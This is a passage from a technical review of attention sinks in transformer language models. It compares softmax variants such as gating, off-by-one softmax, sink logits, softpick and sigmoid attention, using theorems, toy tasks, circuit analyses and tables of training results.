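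A gate doesn't remove every reason for a sink. If a head's output depends on finding a match elsewhere in the text, its gate may have to stay open in case there is one. When there is none, softmax still has to put the weight somewhere. Fu and colleagues note that implicit gates can still form inside gated attention for this kind of reason. The head's output then depends on the product of the explicit and implicit gates, $g_i(1 - A_{i1})$.

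Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, object that the sink term in off-by-one softmax and gpt-oss does not depend on the input, and that a gate leaves softmax's sum-to-one rule in place. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the LSE does depend on the input. A vector $b$ shared by all the keys cancels out under softmax, but with an added denominator term it shifts the LSE by $q_i \cdot b/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the head can raise or lower its total attention weight through the query alone. (Position encodings that rotate the keys make the shift somewhat uneven.) A learned sink logit can therefore act like a token-dependent gate, although training is not guaranteed to find this solution.

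Their own proposal multiplies softmax's weights by a factor $\alpha$ computed from the current token, then adds $(\alpha_{\text{ma}} - \alpha)/N$ to each, where $\alpha_{\text{ma}}$ is a running average of $\alpha$ and $N$ is the number of keys. For a query that sees all $N$ keys, these weights sum to $\alpha_{\text{ma}}$ whatever $\alpha$ is. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the head averages all the tokens evenly instead of adding nothing. Removing the requirement that weights sum to one is therefore not enough to let a head output nothing.

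The second objection, about the sum-to-one rule, matters more for anyone interpreting the heads. With off-by-one softmax, a learned sink logit or softpick, each row of the attention map adds up to the total weight, so a faint row means that the head is taking in little, provided that the software doesn't rescale the rows. A gated head's row always adds up to one, so it can show a sharp, sensible-looking pattern at a token where the gate is 0.01 and the head adds almost nothing. One has to multiply the row by $g_i$ to see what the head does there.

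Per-dimension gates are harder to interpret, because no single number can correct the attention row for the gate's effect. They also let the same head copy different features at different tokens, even where its attention map looks the same. A per-head gate only scales the fixed product $W_O W_V$, whereas a per-dimension gate changes it to $W_O\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, where $\text{diag}(g_i)$ is a matrix with the gate values on its diagonal.

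## Why softmax heads form sinks: theorems, toy tasks and circuit analyses

A no-op sink gives an ordinary softmax head a kind of gate, but this doesn't prove that the head needs a sink or explain why training produces sinks so reliably.

### A task that no softmax head can solve without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) defines a task in which a head must act at one token and output nothing at every other token. The first three entries of each token's vector label it as the beginning-of-text token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining entries (at least two) hold random content, except in the beginning-of-text token, where they are zero. Each sequence has one trigger, at a random position $j$. The model must output the mean of tokens 2 to $j$ at the trigger and the zero vector everywhere else. The loss is the largest error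 across all positions in all possible sequences.

The theorem covers a single softmax head with no feed-forward layer. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a loss level $\eta > 0$ such that every head with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i.$$

This holds however the head was trained.

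The proof relies on a head having only one value map. With $V = W_O W_V$, token $h$ contributes $A_{ih} V x_h$ to the output at position $i$. At position 1 the head can attend only to token 1, so it outputs $V x_1$, which must be tiny because the target is zero. If the next token is an ordinary token $z$, the output at position 2 is $A_{21} V x_1 + A_{22} V z$. This must also be near zero, and $V x_1$ is tiny, so $A_{22} V z$ is tiny too. Adding more tokens to a softmax row only lowers the existing weights, so repeating the argument with a third token shows that every ordinary token's contribution is tiny on its own. This rules out a head whose large contributions cancel.

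Suppose the head nevertheless gives ordinary tokens substantial weight at some non-trigger position, on more than a negligible share of inputs. Then $V x_h$ must be close to zero for those tokens, so the value map erases their content. The same $V$ applies at the trigger, where the correct output depends on that content. Take two erased tokens $z$ and $z'$ that differ in one content entry, and put each in front of the same trigger $t$ at position 3. The correct outputs differ by $(z - z')/2$, but the head's outputs can differ noticeably only along $Vt$. With two or more content entries, we can choose $z - z'$ so that it doesn't lie along $Vt$. The head must then fail on one of the two sequences, which contradicts the low loss.

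Because $V x_1$ is tiny, the sink in the theorem is a no-op. Fesser and colleagues prove a related result: a head that puts all its weight on one token can keep the norm of its output at or below $\delta$ only if that token's value vector has norm at most $\delta$. They also trained a single head to suppress its output under a certain condition. In every run they tested, it learned a sink instead of spreading its weight over value vectors that cancel.

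### Which normalisers escape the proof

ReLU attention replaces softmax's exponentials with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and doesn't divide the results by their sum. Ran-Milo's version divides by the number of tokens after the first, so $A_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(s_{ij})/(i-1)$ for $i > 1$. The query and key matrices can be chosen so that the score is 1 when the query is the trigger and the key is the trigger or an ordinary token, and 0 otherwise. When the trigger is at position $i$, tokens 2 to $i$ each get a weight of $1/(i-1)$, so the head outputs exactly their mean. At all other positions every weight is zero. The loss is zero, and the first token never receives attention.

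Ran-Milo notes that the proof needs only two properties of softmax: the weights in a row sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a key never raises another key's weight. Off-by-one softmax lacks the first property and can solve the task without a sink. If the pairs that scored 1 under ReLU score $B$ and all others score $-B$, the weights approach $1/(j-1)$ at the trigger and 0 elsewhere as $B$ grows. The same scores work for softpick and for a learned sink logit, while an output gate only needs to read the trigger label. These constructions don't guarantee that training will find a solution without a sink.

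In Ran-Milo's experiments on 16-token sequences, training found a solution without a sink for ReLU attention. On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, a trained softmax head put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation, while a ReLU head put almost none there.

For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one layer has a sink at one non-trigger position. In a trained model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head had strong sinks. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no weight, although the model solved the task. The ReLU versions had no sinks at either size.

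The task differs from language modelling in ways that limit what the theorem implies. A language model is trained on its final predictions, so no single head has to output zero, because other heads or feed-forward layers can cancel what it adds. The deeper theorem also leaves out feed-forward layers and the residual stream, although Ran-Milo's deeper experiments do include residual connections. In the task, the content of every ordinary token matters at the trigger, but a real head may never need the content of full stops, for example, and could put its spare weight on them. The theorem also gives no value for $\eta$, so one can't check whether a trained model's loss is low enough for it to apply.

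### Heads that are active at some tokens and dormant at others

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, used a toy task closer to language. Each of its 64 characters normally depends only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a trigger character (t, e or the space), the next character repeats the one just before the trigger. A feed-forward layer can learn the ordinary transitions, but copying requires attention.

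A transformer with one head and one feed-forward layer learned this division of labour. At triggers the head attended to the previous character, and elsewhere it attended to the beginning-of-text token, which had the smallest value vector. Zeroing the attention layer ruined the copying but did not affect ordinary predictions. Guo and colleagues call such a head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. They found a similar head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code. Zeroing that head harms the model's performance mainly on code.

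They also explain why a strong sink and a small value vector develop together. When the first token's value vector is small, raising its score dilutes the irrelevant values of other tokens, so training raises the score. When the score is high, the head's output consists mostly of the first token's value vector, so training removes any part of that vector that changes the predictions. In a simplified version of the model, Guo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed harmless value vector, the score grows without limit, like $\frac{1}{2}\ln t$ in training time $t$. The full toy model had nearly solved both parts of the task after 1,000 steps, but its sink kept strengthening long afterwards, so the strength of a sink is a poor guide to how much a model needs it.

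Their theory and Ran-Milo's differ on whether a sink is necessary because they assume different inputs. The simplified model, which doesn't need a sink, assumes that each character occurs equally often in every context, so the contributions of all tokens other than the first always add up to the same vector. Whatever the first token's score, some value vector for it cancels that sum exactly. In Ran-Milo's task the content is random, so no fixed value vector can cancel it, and real text is much closer to this case.

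When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, the toy model learned both parts within 200 steps, with no sink and no shrinking value vector. They also examined training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose to between 0.9 and 1, while the value vectors of those tokens shrank more than those of other tokens. They consider the evidence that the scores grow logarithmically in OLMo inconclusive.

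### Concentration as a by-product of gradient descent

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, ask whether attention would concentrate on one token even if the task gave it no reason to. Their model of a head is a trainable value matrix multiplied by the softmax of trainable scores $a_i$. Let $A_i$ be the resulting weights, and let $u_i$ measure how far token $i$'s value vector points in the direction that lowers the loss. For a classification loss, and in the limit of very small training steps, the scores and values change at the rates

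$$\dot a_i \propto A_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_i \propto A_i, \qquad \bar u = \sum_j A_j u_j$$

A token's score rises during training when its value is more useful than the weighted average, $\bar u$, and a token with more weight gets larger updates to its value. Small initial differences therefore grow. Varre and colleagues prove that one token eventually takes all the weight, even though many other mixtures would give the same output. With a regression loss, the gradient fades sooner and the weights concentrate only partly. Sigmoid and ReLU attention did not show the effect. They have no $\bar u$ term, because each weight depends only on its own score.

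This result explains a different kind of sink from the one in the two toy tasks: the winning token's value keeps growing, whereas in Guo and colleagues' account it shrinks. It shows why a head that should add the same vector at every token would take that vector from a single token, as a broadcast sink does, but it doesn't explain no-op sinks. The proof also assumes that the gradient points in a fixed direction, which real training doesn't guarantee.

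Varre and colleagues replaced softmax's exponential with several other positive functions in small transformers that had to spot a repeated pair of tokens. Dividing by the sum consistently produced more sink heads than skipping the division. This suggests that normalisation matters more than the exponential in forming sinks.

They then compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention, matched in hyperparameters and training compute. For each head, they measured the share of its total weight that goes to the highest-scoring token, and this share was clearly higher in the softmax model. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a head that attends sharply to the previous word from one with a sink on the first token, so the comparison is better evidence that softmax heads concentrate their attention than that they form sinks.

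### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model as a whole. Attention mixes information between tokens, and over many layers or a long text this can make the tokens' representations too similar to tell apart. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how strongly a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ in the last layer. The bound is a sum over all paths from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, and each path contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If every head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, each step between two other tokens has a weight of at most 0.1 in each head, so a path with several such steps adds very little to the bound.

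This is only an upper limit, and it leaves out the effect of the change on the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues therefore also measured the spread directly, by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B (for example, "greatest" to "best"). The change altered other tokens' representations much more when the beginning-of-text token was missing. Some of this difference may come from general damage to the model, because removing the token also raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in small models they had trained with it always in first place.

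If this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Using a strict threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sink rates of 46% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. They also trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. All reached a similar loss, but the models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

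Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report results that are hard to reconcile with the over-mixing explanation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and raising the maximum text length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the sink rate (42.1% and 46.0%). When they computed the training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink rate fell to 13.0% with no loss in perplexity. If sinks mainly prevented over-mixing in long texts, training on long contexts alone should have kept them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones matter. Over-mixing may still contribute, especially in very deep models, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

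A head can also limit mixing without a sink if each token attends only to itself, since no information then moves between tokens. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) points out that existing results on over-smoothing, a form of over-mixing, don't rule out this diagonal pattern, and finds that it is common in pretrained transformers. Such a head may still add a long vector to the residual stream, so it can prevent mixing without abstaining.

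### From massive activations to sinks

In Ran-Milo's task the first token comes with a fixed label, but a language model has to make its own constant token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace how Llama and Qwen models do this. Massive activations first appear in the output of one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks. In Llama-2-7B the source is the feed-forward block of the second layer. These blocks multiply two linear functions of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the few affected dimensions, the output is approximately

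$$\lambda\,(d \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalised input, $d$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. The affected dimensions share almost the same $d$, which explains why they always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token aligns with this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore the same linear function of its own vector in every text, and training can adjust that function so that the output points along $d$. In each of the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items became spike tokens when placed first, but they rarely did in later positions. Full stops and line breaks align with $d$ in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. A late block cancels the spikes by adding values of the opposite sign.

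Normalisation then shrinks the other entries to nearly zero. In Llama-2-7B it scales each hidden state to a length of 64 (the square root of its 4,096 dimensions), so a dominant entry of 2,622 becomes about 64 and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.005. All spike tokens therefore get nearly the same key, whatever the text. A head whose queries point towards that key has a sink.

This pathway is common but not essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one training choice at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model:

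| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

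Changing the normalisation removes most of the massive activations but keeps the sinks, and training only on long contexts does the reverse. In a three-layer version of Guo and colleagues' toy model, replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent also removed the massive activations but left the sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients passing through the value vectors and has the same effect.

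*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations and not from softmax, because sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. That order can show how a particular trained model builds its sinks, but some models have sinks without massive activations, which is evidence against massive activations being the general cause. The order also varies between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Qiu and colleagues of the Qwen team have proposed that massive activations have another role, which is to rescale the rest of the hidden state through normalisation.

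### One function, several circuits

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified a sink circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a trained bias $b_Q$ to every query, so each attention score contains a term that doesn't depend on the querying token:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

This term is unusually large for the first token. GPT-2 adds a trained position vector to each token's embedding. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in three dimensions, which are the ones that $b_Q$ and the key matrix together weight most heavily. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* lists the same three dimensions.

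Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 short texts by measuring the share of attention that goes from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token. This share is normally 56.3%. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut it to 1.7%, whereas erasing the identity of the first word left it at 56.1%. Swapping the two position signals after the first feed-forward layer cut it to 3.5%, but swapping the raw position vectors at that point left it at 55.7%, so later layers depend on the processed signal. Removing $b_Q$, the query bias, left 25.1%, and zeroing the key matrix at the three dimensions left 36.7%. Both clearly matter, but much of the sink has other causes.

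Sinks can form without any one of these parts. Many models with sinks have no query bias, and researchers have also found sinks in transformers without feed-forward layers and in transformers without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form through different circuits in different architectures.

This is compatible with the necessity theorem, which covers where the weight must go but not how the model produces the high score. Finding sinks in models that lack a particular component suggests that sinks don't depend on it. Since so many circuits produce the same pattern, they may share a cause, and softmax's sum-to-one rule is the obvious candidate. This evidence is indirect, because the models also have similar training data and optimisers, and Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about what the GPT-2 sink is for.

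The GPT-2 circuit also resembles a learned sink logit. Since $\Delta_1$ is the same for every query in a head, it acts as a fixed threshold that the scores of other tokens must exceed, much like $s_{\text{sink}}$ in gpt-oss. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in layer 24 of OLMo when they appended 128 different tokens to the same short text. Within each head, the first token's score was nearly the same for all 128. An ordinary softmax head can vary its threshold with the query, but much of the threshold appears to be constant in these two models. A learned sink logit could therefore replace much of what the sink does without changing when the head abstains.

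## Models trained from scratch with a changed normaliser

Researchers test directly whether the sum-to-one rule causes sinks by training models that differ only in how they turn attention scores into weights. The models compared below have 10 million to 3 billion parameters. They are much smaller than current flagship models, but large enough to develop sinks under softmax.

### Sigmoid attention with and without a denominator

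Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. In the softmax model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the final sink rate was 18.18%. They then replaced softmax's exponential with a sigmoid, either on its own or divided by the sum over all visible tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \sigma(s_{il})}$$

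In the first version, each weight depends only on its own score, so the weights can sum to anything from zero to the number of visible tokens. Another version uses a function that equals $e^{s}$ for negative scores and $s + 1$ for positive ones.

| Attention | Weights must sum to one | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by its sum | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
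| Sigmoid alone | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| $e^{s}$ or $s+1$ alone | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether they divide each row of attention weights by its sum, and sinks form only in the model that does. When measuring the sink rate in models without this division, Gu and colleagues first divided each row by its sum, so small weights don't explain the near-zero rates.

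The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with the plain sigmoid. The sigmoid model had no massive activations, and later fine-tuning was stable. Its loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07 for softmax, whereas the small sigmoid model had done slightly better than softmax. When training starts, scores are near zero, so plain sigmoid attention sets each weight near 0.5, and a token that sees 2,048 others gives them a total weight of about 1,024. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, attribute the instability that others have seen in sigmoid attention to the large early outputs this produces.

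Sink rates also depend on how a model is trained. When Gu and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.1 to 0.5, the softmax model's sink rate rose from 18% to 41%. At a weight decay of 5.0 the sinks disappeared, but the loss rose to 5.24, so the model had barely learned. A low sink rate can therefore result from poor training, and sink rates from different studies are hard to compare.

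### An extra key with a value of zero

Gu and colleagues also trained a model that kept softmax but gave each head one extra trained key with a value of zero. This key works like a learned sink logit whose threshold depends on the query. With it, 73.34% of heads put more than 0.3 of their weight on the extra key, no head put that much on the first token, and the loss hardly changed, at 3.72. Adding a trained vector to each head's output instead of the extra key left first-token sinks in 17.53% of heads.

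They then gave the extra key a fixed value vector and varied its length. At length 1, 70% of heads still relied on the extra key. This fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, where 26% of heads again had a sink on the first token. So when the extra key adds a large unwanted vector, the ordinary sink develops again during training. This is good evidence for the no-op reading, at least in small models, because changing what the sink adds changes where the attention goes.

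73% of heads use the extra key, although only 18% had a sink before. Data from Wang (2026), *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, help explain the difference. Wang trained models with 10 million to 350 million parameters on educational web text, using three random seeds for each design and the same data order throughout. In the 124-million-parameter softmax model, the first token received only 6.0% of all attention. With a learned sink logit, it received 0.5%, but the sink term received 31%, far more than the first token had lost.

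Much of the difference came from tokens with short value vectors. In the softmax model, 36% of attention went to tokens whose value vectors were in the shortest quarter for that head and text. With the sink logit, this share fell to 20%. At 350 million parameters, it fell from 46% to 13%, and 53% of attention went to the sink term. Softmax heads appear to spread much of their idle weight over many tokens that add little, which a sink rate based on the first token alone does not measure. The sink logit also let heads use the first token like any other. Its value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens under softmax and 0.99 times with the sink logit.

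The sink logit lowered loss only slightly, by 0.0185 in the 10-million-parameter models and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the three seeds gave improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. Two runs of the same comparison can therefore differ by more than 0.02, and most studies in this area can't measure this variation because they train each design only once.

Bae and colleagues compared ordinary softmax with a version that has a learned sink logit, in models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 20 billion tokens by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The two designs had training losses within 0.01 of each other at every size. The sink-logit models had worse perplexity on C4, a collection of general web text (81.5 against 71.7 at the smallest size, 48.5 against 44.9 at the largest), but their average accuracy on reasoning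 tests was equal or slightly better. Because there was only one run per design and the measures disagree, I would not conclude that a sink logit makes a model better or worse at these sizes.

A drop in first-token attention doesn't prove that heads can output nothing. Bae and colleagues' own method, affine scaling, lowered first-token attention further than the sink logit did, although it doesn't give heads this ability. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports much weaker sinks in a 152-million-parameter model that keeps softmax but rescales each head's averaged value vector to a standard size. With this change, attending to a token with a tiny value vector no longer produces a tiny output, so the sink may weaken because it no longer works as a no-op.

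### Off-by-one softmax and Miller's prediction

Miller predicted that off-by-one softmax would fix outliers, and Kaul and colleagues tested this in GPT-2-style models of several sizes. The table gives their results at 130 million parameters, after 320,000 training steps. The third column is the share of query-head pairs in which the first token gets the most attention. OrthoAdam modifies Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates).

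| Attention and optimiser | Perplexity | First token gets most attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Off-by-one, Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Off-by-one, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Off-by-one softmax almost eliminated first-token dominance without worsening perplexity. It also cut the first token's kurtosis by two thirds, but left the other tokens' kurtosis unchanged. Miller was therefore right about the sinks but only partly right about the outliers. The remaining outliers are residual sinks, which occupy the same few dimensions of the hidden state on nearly every token.

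Kaul and colleagues trace the outlier activations in the hidden state to Adam. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Because it does this separately for each parameter, its updates depend on the choice of axes for the hidden state, unlike those of plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent gave hidden states with a kurtosis of 3.2, close to that of a normal distribution, but the model's perplexity was 33.4 after training for eight times as long as the Adam models, which reached about 27.

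OrthoAdam tries to combine Adam's speed with the well-behaved activations of gradient descent. It multiplies the gradient $g$ by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation that stays fixed throughout training, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, Q^{\top} \text{Adam}(Q g)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Any single coordinate that Adam favours is now a mixture of many parameters, so large updates no longer pile up in one hidden dimension.

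Removing the outliers also required a third change, which all four models in the table share. The usual normalisation layer has a trained scale for each dimension, and Kaul and colleagues replaced these scales with a single one for the whole vector. In shorter runs that combined the single scale with off-by-one softmax and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0. It was 381 when only the single scale was swapped back for separate scales, and 323 when only off-by-one softmax was swapped back for ordinary softmax.

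A finding by Qiu, Huang and colleagues suggests why the separate scales matter. In models with residual sinks, an outlier dimension has a huge entry but a tiny scale, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. The huge entry makes normalisation shrink the other entries, and the tiny scale then removes the huge entry itself. The model can therefore use the outlier to control the size of the rest of the vector, which a single shared scale doesn't allow.

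Qiu, Huang and colleagues go further and argue that such outliers are essential for training. In their models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens, capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. Replacing the normalisation layers with a function that treats each entry separately raised the loss by 0.259. But Kaul and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had a kurtosis of about 3 and a perplexity of 13.3, against 13.4 for the ordinary model. A model may well depend on outliers if the rest of its design lets it use them, but they are not essential for training in general.

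The two groups agree on what the attention normaliser affects. Qiu, Huang and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which computes weights without softmax or any other normalisation. Its largest activation was 510, compared with 6,000 with softmax. The massive activations on particular tokens disappeared, but the residual sinks remained.

Kaul and colleagues tested compression only on an ordinary model and one with all their changes. When they rounded the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter models to 4 bits with a simple method, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 in the ordinary model and from 13.3 to 13.6 in the modified one. The benefit was much smaller in a Llama-style design with 130 million parameters, where perplexity after rounding was 21.5 in the ordinary model and 19.7 in the modified one. They did not run this test on the off-by-one model with ordinary Adam, so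 the results don't show whether Miller's change alone makes models easier to compress. The kurtosis figures suggest that it would help less than Miller hoped.

### Softpick at two sizes

Softpick changes the weights more radically, since it gives every negative score a weight of exactly zero. Zuhri and colleagues trained softmax and softpick models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens, and with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens. They used the same settings for both functions.

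| | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Sink rate, threshold 0.2 | 68.3% | 0% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Kurtosis | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| Attention weights that are exactly zero | 4.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
| WikiText perplexity | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |

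(WikiText is a set of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The softmax models have some exact zeros because very small numbers round to zero.)

Zuhri and colleagues report much larger kurtosis figures than Kaul and colleagues because they pooled the activations from all layers and tokens before computing kurtosis, whereas Kaul and colleagues computed it for each token and layer and then averaged. The figures can therefore be meaningfully compared only within a study. In Zuhri and colleagues' study, softpick reduced kurtosis about a hundredfold in the small model and 34-fold in the large one.

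Softpick's sink rate of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zuhri and colleagues applied the threshold to the raw weights, without first dividing each row by its sum as Gu and colleagues did for sigmoid attention. Softpick's raw weights can be very small. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) gives an example from the 340-million-parameter model in which the largest weight is 0.0625. A head like that could send all its remaining attention to the first token and still fall far below the threshold. The attention maps and the drop in kurtosis make it likely that the sinks are gone, but a sink rate computed from renormalised weights would be better evidence.

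#### Results after quantisation

Zuhri and colleagues also quantised the models, storing the weights with fewer bits. At 340 million parameters, softpick's advantage appeared mainly at 3 bits and below. With GPTQ, a common quantisation method, the 3-bit softmax model had a WikiText perplexity of 34.57 and the softpick model 31.53. At 2 bits, perplexity was 4,082 for softmax and 893 for softpick, so neither model was usable. At 8 bits, the softmax model was still slightly ahead.

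At 1.8 billion parameters, 3-bit quantisation raised perplexity by 27% with softmax and 22% with softpick. But softpick's perplexity was higher before quantisation and stayed higher afterwards (21.77 against 19.24). With a second method, HQQ, the 2-bit and 3-bit results are identical to each other and almost identical to the unquantised model's. This is implausible, since HQQ ruined the smaller softmax model at 2 bits, and I suspect the quantisation didn't take effect in those runs.

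#### The cost in loss

Softpick's final training loss was 0.004 higher than softmax's in the small model and 0.12 higher in the large one. The first gap is well within the variation between seeds that Wang observed, but the second is far outside it and corresponds to a perplexity about 13% higher. Tuning the settings for softpick might close some of this gap. Zuhri and colleagues suggest two other causes, underscoring (the dilution of relevant weights by many negative scores) and heads that stay inactive for most of training.

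#### Retrieval from long texts

One might expect exact zeros to help a model find a single fact in a long text. Zuhri and colleagues used the passkey test, in which a model must repeat a number hidden in filler text:

| Text length in tokens | 890 | 1,983 | 3,075 | 4,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 340M | 95.5% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Softpick, 340M | 94.0% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |

Softpick brought no gain, and it failed more severely in tests by Sood and colleagues. Their softpick model with 130 million parameters found the target number in 99.8% of texts of about 1,024 tokens, but their model with 230 million parameters never found it in 500 attempts. They consider this consistent with underscoring.

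Two of their other results count against the explanation that softpick fails because negative scores dilute the relevant weights. The larger model that Zuhri and colleagues released, which has 340 million parameters, succeeded in 96.7% of cases in the same length range. Sood and colleagues also trained a variant that computes the same weights as softpick but ignores the effect of negative scores on the denominator when calculating gradients. At 230 million parameters, this variant found the number every time at 1,024 tokens and 77.6% of the time at 2,048. Negative scores dilute the relevant weights in both models, so the failure must come from how the softpick model trained, and with only one run of each it could be bad luck.

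The softpick experiments also show why underscoring, the dilution of attention weights, is hard to remove. It comes from $N$, the negative scores' part of softpick's denominator $P + N$. Without $N$, the denominator is close to zero whenever all the positive scores in a row are tiny, and the gradients grow roughly like $1/P$. Such rows are common at the start of training. If each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, a query that sees $t$ keys has no positive scores with probability $2^{-t}$. Summed over a text, this gives an average of about one such query per head, mostly near the beginning.

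When Sood and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only $P$ in the denominator, gradient norms exceeded $10^{12}$ and the loss never improved on random guessing. Starting from the trained 340-million-parameter model, they could gradually reduce $N$'s contribution to 11% and still score 96.7% on short passkey texts, but retrieval collapsed when the contribution reached zero. So $N$ both dilutes attention and keeps training stable.

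### Eight variants after 10,000 steps

Zuhri and colleagues also compared softpick with seven alternatives in the same 340-million-parameter design. Each run lasted 10,000 steps (about 5 billion tokens), a tenth of the full training.

| Variant | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | Kurtosis | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 6,453 | 0.16% |
| Rectified-only softmax | 25.60% | 11,055 | 60.70% |
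| Off-by-one softmax | 16.36% | 574 | 0.12% |
| Learned sink logit | 8.78% | 1,800 | 0.05% |
| ReLU softmax | 4.56% | 453 | 29.08% |
| Gated attention | 2.00% | 136 | 0.73% |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 282 | 92.74% |
| Scaled softpick | 0.00% | 171 | 91.95% |

Rectified-only softmax drops negative scores and applies ordinary softmax to the rest. Scaled softpick multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

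Sink rate and kurtosis rank the variants differently. Gated attention has the lowest kurtosis but still has a few sinks. The learned sink logit has about half as many sinks as off-by-one softmax but three times the kurtosis. Rectified-only softmax has fewer sinks than softmax but much higher kurtosis. These results fit the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that a model can have sinks without massive activations, or massive activations without sinks. Anyone choosing a variant for low-precision storage should therefore check the activations directly, because the sink rate is a poor substitute.

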